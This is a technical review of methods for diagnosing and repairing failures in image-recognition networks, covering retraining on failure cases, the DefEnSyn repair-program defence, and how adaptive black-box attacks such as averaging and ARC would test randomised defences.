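Training on failures gave higher box precision than standard augmentation for every search method, and higher box recall for all but one. But all the test images are failures of the original detector, which puts that detector at a disadvantage. A second detector trained on the same 1,500 images with a different random seed would probably get some of them right. The trial also has no comparison group trained with 750 random new images.

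In the last row, 250 failures obtained with the error table did about as well as 750 others, but the table may not be the reason, because 250 failures may be enough wherever they come from. In another experiment in the same paper, Dreossi and colleagues varied how many random failures they added, and about 255 gave a box precision of 82.0%, compared with 80.0% for 750.

The error table did make failures easier to find, but its advantage over the best alternative was small. In 10,000 attempts, a search restricted to settings identified from the table found 329 failures, compared with 287 for the even search, which used no table, and 103 for uniform random search. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks, includes this kind of retraining and offers several ways to choose images from the table.

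### From a learned rule to a retrained network

Retraining a network on scenes that match Kim and colleagues' rules, which Scenic can generate, would test whether rules found by search can make the network more robust. Kim and colleagues suggest this use for the scenes, but their preprint, last revised in June 2020, reports no trial. The published version (Kim, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) does not seem to add one. Its abstract mentions only understanding and debugging, and its supplement contains only scene descriptions, programs and images.

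An industrial study from the same year did retrain its network after diagnosing the failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) examined an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. They searched for conditions in which the aircraft strayed from the line, sorted the failures into distinct cases and confirmed the causes with further tests. Retraining eliminated several of these cases and improved the system's overall performance.

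### Trials on photographs since 2025

Recent trials mostly describe failures with attributes that a vision-language model assigns to photographs. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for attribute values that are rare in the data and on which the network is less accurate than average, such as red hair for a network that detects lipstick. An image generator edits ordinary training photographs to give them these attributes, and a second model removes failed edits. The tests use real photographs, unlike those in the two SqueezeDet trials.

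Xu and colleagues targeted two weaknesses, pink objects and fabric textures, in a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. Adding 100 edited images to the 10,400 training photographs raised its overall accuracy from 71.8% to 74.1%. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.8% on pink objects and from 65.9% to 75.6% on fabric textures. It did not change on photographs with rocks in the background, which they had not targeted. They conclude that the gains are concentrated on the targeted weaknesses.

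Most of the overall gain came from photographs outside the pink-object and fabric groups. The validation set has 2,600 photographs, so the gain amounts to 59 more correct answers. The figures for pink objects are consistent with five more correct answers in a group of 103 photographs. Because the method targets only rare attributes, the fabric group can have at most 130 photographs, and it contributes at most 12 more correct answers. That leaves at least 42 from outside both groups. This might be good news, since the retraining helped with photographs the rules don't cover. But an untargeted method that also edits training images gained 1.2 points with 100 images, so about half of the overall gain may not require a diagnosis.

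A better control used CLIP, where yellow hair was a diagnosed weakness and red hair was equally rare but not a weakness. Training on yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.1 points, while training on red hair lowered accuracy on the red-hair group by 0.8 points. The two had similar effects on overall accuracy. Choosing a diagnosed weakness to train on therefore seems to matter more for accuracy on that group than for overall accuracy.

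Xu and colleagues also counted weak groups before and after retraining, and the number fell from 10 to 4 on the lipstick task. However, they used the same validation photographs to find the groups and to recount them. Some groups look weak by chance, and these would tend to recover after any retraining.

Two other systems repair networks with real photographs, which avoids the problems of generated images. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, enumerate combinations of attributes much as the grammar for road scenes does, and drop any combination with fewer than ten images, along with any longer combination that contains it. They then select images that match the worst combinations from a pool, and report better repairs than earlier methods. *GH-ESD* tests whether a description found on one dataset can be used on another. It takes the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person" from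 one benchmark, finds matching photographs in the training set of another, COCO, and gives them more weight in training. This significantly improved the detection of bicycles in general. *CB-SLICE*, another recent system, leaves repair to future work.

Some systems generate training data without first finding a rule that the failures share. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), a language model analyses a vision-language model's wrong answers one by one and turns each into a prompt for a new training image. Comparing this approach with one that generates images from a rule, using the same number of images for each, would show what the rule contributes.

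### When random data does better

Most trials lack a comparison with random data, but *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) includes one. The network had to recognise simple shapes, and its training data had two planted flaws. Each shape always appeared in its own range of horizontal positions, and only 5 of 40 orientations occurred. A statistical test on generated images identified both flaws, and Sarkar added 3,000 images aimed at them.

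| Added images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| 3,000 targeted | 79.0% |
| 3,000 random | 82.4% |
| 3,000 with all settings varied widely | 85.1% |

Retraining on targeted images helped a great deal, but less than retraining on random images. The planted flaws explain why. The original training data lacked 35 of 40 orientations, so about seven in eight random images show an orientation the network has never seen. Random positions also break the link between position and shape. Almost every random image therefore addresses at least one flaw. In contrast, only about 1% of random images made Dreossi and colleagues' detector fail, so 750 of them would contain about eight failures. A rule should be most useful when failures are this rare, but the comparison with random data is missing for this case.

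Sarkar also tried a penalty that discourages the network from relying on a particular feature. In a second task, outlining objects in generated scenes, the penalty reduced the network's sensitivity to the background but greatly increased its sensitivity to camera angle and light, an effect Sarkar calls sensitivity transfer. The practical harm was small, because the network still scored 0.998 out of 1, but a trial that measured only sensitivity to the background would have missed the change.

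A network can also improve on generated test images without improving on real ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained image classifiers only on generated images. A ResNet-50 trained on images from one version of Stable Diffusion scored 79.6% on new generated images and 45.5% on real photographs. When the training images came from Qwen, a newer generator, the scores were 97.9% and 9.9%. Adding a few generated images to a real training set should harm accuracy on real images far less, but high scores on generated scenes are weak evidence of how a network will perform on real roads.

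### Near variants of a rule

A network can learn to handle the replacement in a rule without losing the weakness behind it. Ribeiro and colleagues' film-review network learns a separate set of numbers for each word and each pair of adjacent words. Training on "movie → film" mostly adjusts the numbers for those two words and their neighbours, and does little to make the network treat "picture" or "flick" the same way. Similarly, a network that has learned to handle "colour" may still fail on "grey". The reported error rates would not reveal this, because the test sentences use the same replacements as the training sentences.

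*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) deals with the same problem when testing which rule a language model has learned. If the intended rule is "contains the word 'dog'", only an input with "DOG" shows whether capital letters matter. The paper uses 15 kinds of altered input, including a translated word and a longer word that contains the original. A model with a perfect score on these could still have learned the intended rule plus an exception that no test input triggers.

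An engineer can easily generate near variants of a failure rule by changing one condition at a time. After retraining on "distance under 9 m and night", they could test scenes at 9 to 12 m, at dusk, and with close cars at night in a different simulator. If the failure rate falls sharply at 8.9 m but not at 9.1 m, the network has learned the boundary of the rule. Training on a looser rule should make this less likely, which may be why the broader "close car" program worked better for Fremont and colleagues.

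Running the original search again on the retrained network is also useful, because its new failures may not fit the old rule. Dreossi and colleagues did this for three rounds. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 98%, and failures seemed to become harder to find. The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped a fourth after more than 50. But each completed search found new failures, and some old ones came back. The third round lowered box precision on the first round's test failures from 86% to between 71% and 84%, although the training data still included similar failures from that round.

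## Repair experiments: short programs inserted into a trained network

DefEnSyn, which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen presented at the Static Analysis Symposium in Singapore in October 2025, synthesises short repair programs that overwrite a few of a network's internal values just before the last layer. It leaves the trained weights unchanged, whereas retraining adjusts all of them. Unlike OPPSLA's programs, which attack a network, these are meant to fix one, and nobody has to describe the weakness first.

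### Rewriting features before the last layer

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen split a network into an encoder E, which turns an image x into a list of m features v₁, …, vₘ, and a classifier C, which turns the features into class scores. They insert a repair program P between the two, so the network computes C(P(E(x))). In their experiments, m is between 256 and 512, and C is only the last layer, so each class score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

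An attack on the pixels can change the answer only by changing some of these features. In a CIFAR-10 network, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen found that Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels, changes most features slightly and a few substantially. Features also partly duplicate one another. In their example, feature 4 is among the ten that change most under the Square attack. Feature 8 changes less and has a strong negative correlation with feature 4, so it could replace feature 4.

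Suppose that on ordinary photographs feature 4 is close to 2.4 minus feature 8. A photograph of a cat has v₄ = 1.6 and v₈ = 0.8. An attack lowers v₄ to 0.4 but raises v₈ only to 0.9. If feature 4's weight for "cat" is 0.5 higher than its weight for "dog", the drop of 1.2 in v₄ reduces the lead of "cat" over "dog" by 0.6. The instruction `v4 = 2.4 - v8` sets feature 4 to 1.5, so the change in feature 4 reduces the lead by only 0.05.

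### Searching for the features to rewrite

The language allows simple arithmetic on features and numbers:

```
Program     := Instruction | Instruction ; Program
Instruction := Feature = Value
             | Feature = Operation(Value, Value)
Operation   := add | sub | mul | div | max | min
Value       := Feature | Number
```

Numbers range from −30 to 30, and the network skips any instruction that would divide by zero. The score of a program is

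robust accuracy + λ × clean accuracy,

which DefEnSyn measures on 750 training images and an attacked copy of each, normally with λ = 1.

To save time, DefEnSyn attacks the original network once and stores the features of all 1,500 images. Testing each candidate program then requires running only the last layer, not the encoder, which accounts for most of the computation. The drawback is that the score measures only whether old adversarial examples still fool the repaired network, not whether a new attack on it would succeed.

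With 100 features, there are about 6 million programs of one instruction and about 36 trillion of two, even without counting the different numbers an instruction can contain. DefEnSyn therefore samples a million programs of each length from one to ten. It keeps two probability distributions, one over the features to overwrite and one over the features to compute from, and both start uniform. After each length, it averages the scores of the programs that used each feature, and makes features with high averages more likely in the next round. A good short program need not be the start of a good long one, so DefEnSyn generates every program from scratch and carries over only the probabilities. It stops early if a longer length improves the total score of the best programs by less than 1%.

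At the end, DefEnSyn keeps the 30 best programs, each of which overwrites a different set of features. The defended network picks one of them at random for each image, so an attacker who submits the same image twice may get different scores.

### Reading a repair program

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen give an example for a CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network, under the Square attack with an L2 budget:

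```
v3   = v100 + 3.267
v136 = v2 / v51
v121 = -3.761
```

The third instruction replaces feature 121 with the constant −3.761, so the last layer adds −3.761 times a fixed weight to each class's score. This raises some classes' scores relative to others by the same amount for every image. In a standard Wide-ResNet, the encoder could never produce −3.761, because these features are averages of non-negative values. The first instruction replaces feature 3 with a copy of feature 100, plus a similar constant. The second uses a ratio, which can become very large when feature 51 is close to zero. Only the first instruction looks much like replacing a fragile feature with a more robust duplicate.

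The program is shorter than many failure rules, but it reveals very little about the weakness. It identifies features only by number. Mu and Andreas's formulas could describe features 3, 121 and 136, but even good descriptions wouldn't explain why the search overwrote those features. The attack may exploit feature 121, the network may work just as well without it, or the constant may happen to help on the training images. Deleting one instruction at a time would show which instructions matter, and comparing the overwritten features with those the attack changes most would test the first explanation. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen report neither check. The program also runs on every image instead of sorting inputs into vulnerable and safe ones, so precision and recall don't apply to it.

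DefEnSyn starts from attacked images, which any attack can supply. It doesn't use anything that OPPSLA finds, although Yuviler presents the attack and repair programs together.

### The main results

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks, while DeiT and ViT are transformers.

| Network | Attack | No defence | DefEnSyn | Rival defence |
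|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Square (L∞) | 79.72 / 7.69 | 79.52 / 77.38 | 66.11 / 51.97 (adversarial training) |
| DeiT | Square (L∞) | 79.21 / 4.99 | 78.77 / 76.44 | 67.23 / 54.36 (adversarial training) |
| ResNet-18 | Square (L2) | 71.36 / 55.97 | 71.15 / 70.96 | 50.08 / 49.61 (random noise) |
| ViT | Square (L2) | 69.33 / 54.21 | 69.28 / 69.21 | 62.86 / 62.86 (noise, then denoising) |
| ResNet-18 | Pixle (L0) | 71.04 / 10.71 | 69.98 / 40.75 | 35.13 / 32.53 (hiding random pixels) |
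| ResNet-18 | Sparse-RS (L0) | 71.79 / 6.56 | 70.46 / 65.00 | 35.73 / 34.47 (hiding random pixels) |

DefEnSyn had the highest robust accuracy in every row and reduced clean accuracy by at most about one point. The ConvNeXt programs took an hour to synthesise, compared with 49 hours for adversarial training. DefEnSyn's weakest result was against Pixle, which still overturned about 42% of the correct answers.

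Some of the other results are almost too good, such as ViT's, which went from 6,928 correct answers to 6,921 under attack. Either the programs removed nearly all the adversarial examples that Square could reach, or they prevented Square from finding examples that still exist. All the attacks were black-box, so it is unclear from these accuracies which happened. The comparison with adversarial training is also incomplete, because that method mainly aims to resist attackers with full access to the network.

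### Which part of the defence does the work

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen varied the number of programs in ResNet-18 and DeiT. A single program did not increase robust accuracy under the Square attack. Robust accuracy rose as they added more and levelled off at about 20 programs. Rewriting features therefore doesn't stop the attack unless the rewriting varies from query to query. They expected this, because an attacker can adjust to a fixed program by querying it.

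They also compared the full method with simpler versions, on ResNet-18 under the Square attack with an L∞ budget:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 5.21% |
| A new random program for every input | 27.09% | 26.21% |
| Synthesis without learned probabilities | 69.90% | 59.79% |
| DefEnSyn | 70.83% | 65.00% |

Random programs, which contain no information about the network's weaknesses, ruin its accuracy, but the attack then hardly lowers it further. This suggests that synthesis mainly adds variation that does little harm to clean accuracy. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the images that the damaged network still gets right may be unusually easy.

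The tests of λ support this. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the Square attack left 60.30% robust accuracy without a defence and 83.55% with DefEnSyn. When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen raised λ to 100, so that an attacked image counted only a hundredth as much as a clean one, robust accuracy was still 77.19%, which preserves 73% of the gain. In another test on this network, 10 training images were enough for a gain of almost 20 points, and a search seems unlikely to learn much about a network's weaknesses from so few images.

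A backdoor, or trojan, gives the opposite result. The trigger for the CIFAR-10 network that Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen used is a 3-by-3 white square in the bottom right corner of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the white square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.26% | 15.89% |
| NNRepair, changing the last layer's weights | 71.65% | 19.66% |
| DefEnSyn, 30 programs | 70.29% | 34.18% |
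| DefEnSyn, best program only | 70.69% | 43.06% |

The white square is always the same, so the attacker makes no queries for a random choice of program to disrupt. Random choice usually just replaces the best program with a slightly worse one. The 27-point gain from a single program is therefore the best evidence that rewriting features can repair a weakness. Longer programs also helped here. The repair is only partial, because the white square still reduces accuracy from about 71% to 43%.

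### How random choice misleads an attacker

The Square attack changes a square block of the image and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over its closest rival. Suppose a change would reduce the lead from 0.32 to 0.30, but the choice of program makes each observed lead vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two observations then has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the variation is roughly normal, the attacker misjudges this change 39% of the time. An attack that stores the lowest lead it has seen can do even worse, because after one unusually low reading it may reject useful changes until the same program comes up again.

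*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect with a simpler defence that adds random noise to a network's hidden features. It showed that the attacker is more likely to make a wrong decision when the noise is larger relative to the attacker's step, and when the network's output is more sensitive to the noisy features than to the pixels. Large steps are easier to judge, which might explain why Pixle did better against DefEnSyn, although nobody has tested this.

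The noise required no synthesis and raised DeiT's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 0% to 69.1% under the Square attack with 10,000 queries. Clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 80.8%. The settings differ from DefEnSyn's, so we can't tell from these figures which defence is better. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen cite this work but do not compare DefEnSyn with the noise, although that would have been the most useful comparison.

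### Attacks that know about the defence

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen assume an attacker who adapts by making many queries, but "adaptive attack" usually means one that also uses knowledge of the defence. Against a randomised defence, the obvious adaptation is to submit each image several times and average the scores, which is called expectation over transformation. In the cat example, averaging 30 queries per image would reduce the rate of wrong decisions from 39% to about 6%.

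Nguyen and colleagues tested this on their own defence. On a CIFAR-10 network, the noise gave 58.4% robust accuracy against Square with 10,000 queries. When Square averaged ten queries at a time, with the same total number of queries, robust accuracy fell to 23.1%. But averaging also leaves the attacker with fewer steps. Against NES, an attack that estimates gradients, averaging raised robust accuracy from 77.9% to 86.0%.

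Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, avoided this problem by fixing the number of attack steps at 1,000 and letting the number of queries grow. Against noise on hidden features, Square's success rate rose from 58.9% without averaging to 71.6% with averages of ten. Their own defence, which multiplies all the scores by a random number, was more resistant. Against one version of it, the success rate rose from 36.3% to 42.5%. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness.

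DefEnSyn's randomness should be easier to remove than continuous noise, because 30 programs can produce at most 30 different sets of scores for a given image. If the attacker sees the scores at full precision, about 120 queries are enough on average to see all 30 sets and calculate their exact mean. Dashtbani and colleagues report that Square needs an average of 74 queries to fool an undefended ImageNet network. If each of those took 120 queries, the attack would need about 9,000. The actual number against DefEnSyn would probably be higher, because their attack could change each pixel about three times as much. An attacker who accepted rougher averages would need fewer queries. DefEnSyn may therefore be useful to a service that limits queries, even if averaging defeats it.

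An averaging attack would also show whether the repair has any effect. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, propose a defence without randomness that deliberately distorts the scores to mislead attackers. They note that attackers can average away random changes to the scores, but not a fixed distortion. Averaging away DefEnSyn's randomness would leave the mean of the 30 repaired networks. If ConvNeXt kept about 77% robust accuracy against an averaging attack, the combined repair would be robust to such attacks, but if accuracy fell to about 8%, all the gain would have come from misleading the attacker. The single-program results suggest a large fall, though the mean of 30 programs could be more robust than any one of them.

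Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that combining many answers explains the robustness of one well-known randomised defence. They recommend testing a randomised defence with its random choices fixed. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, had 67% robust accuracy with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise each time. Running DefEnSyn with a single program is roughly the same kind of test, and the gain disappears when this is done. However, Lucas and colleagues focused mainly on attackers with full access, and they accept that randomness can make black-box attacks harder.

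### When has an attack succeeded?

A randomised network can misclassify an image on one query and classify it correctly on the next. Suppose an altered image fools 3 of the 30 programs. Nguyen and colleagues count the attack as successful only if the network's average scores are highest for a wrong class, which they probably aren't here. Robust accuracy averaged over the programs would be 90% for this image. But an attacker who needs only one mistake can keep submitting the image. If each answer is correct with probability p, the probability of N correct answers in a row is pᴺ. With p = 0.9 and N = 20, that is 12%, so the attacker succeeds 88% of the time.

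An ordinary attack can also stop too early. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the search ends once the network gives a wrong answer. Against DefEnSyn, that answer may be specific to the program drawn for that query. If the evaluator then tests the image with a newly drawn program, the network may classify it correctly, and the attack will count as a failure even though it had most of its queries left. The evaluator could avoid this by testing the final image on all 30 programs and continuing the attack until most of them fail.

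Fu and colleagues describe adaptive black-box attacks as largely unexplored. They studied AAA, a defence that reshapes a network's scores so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. Their attack switches between lowering and raising the observed lead whenever it gets stuck, and reduced robust accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%.

### Where averaging falls short

Even an attack that averages over every program can overstate robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied defences that draw one of several networks at random, as DefEnSyn in effect does with its 30 programs. If the defence uses network i with probability αᵢ, its accuracy on an attacked image is the sum of αᵢ over the networks that still classify it correctly. The attacker wants to reduce this sum, but increasing the average loss does not always do so.

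Suppose a defence chooses between two networks with equal probability. The first errs if the attacker moves feature 1 down by at least 0.9, and the second errs if the attacker moves feature 2 down by at least 0.9. The total change can have an L2 length of at most 1. Moving feature 1 down by 1 fools the first network and reduces expected accuracy to 50%. An attack on the average loss treats the networks equally, so it moves both features down by 0.71. This fools neither network, and the defence appears to be 100% accurate under attack.

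Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, targets the networks one at a time and keeps a change if it does not raise expected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, choosing at random between two ResNet-20 networks gave 61.1% robust accuracy against an attack on the average loss, but only 40.7% against ARC. A single adversarially trained network had 45.7% against a standard attack, so the pair was less robust than the simpler defence it was meant to improve on.

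This problem may be milder for DefEnSyn, because its 30 networks share an encoder and differ in at most ten features each. A change that fools one network is likely to fool many others. That would make averaging more informative but also make the defence easier to break.

Recent papers on other randomised defences report stronger tests. *DRIFT* (2025) uses attacks that average gradients over many random passes, and two older defences keep less than 10% robust accuracy against them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports tests with an averaging attack, gradient attacks with progressively more steps, the Square attack, and adversarial examples made on another network. The last of these would be a particularly simple test for DefEnSyn. The attacker would make the examples on the undefended network, continuing until the wrong class had a large lead. This would not require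 querying the defended network, so its random choices could not mislead the search.

An attack with full access would also take little compute. The evaluator can calculate the exact average over all 30 programs with one pass through the encoder, followed by 30 passes through a short program and the last layer. Gradients can pass through every operation in the language, except at isolated points such as a tie between the two arguments of `max`. The evaluator could therefore run both the averaging attack and ARC on all 30 programs without approximating the random choice.
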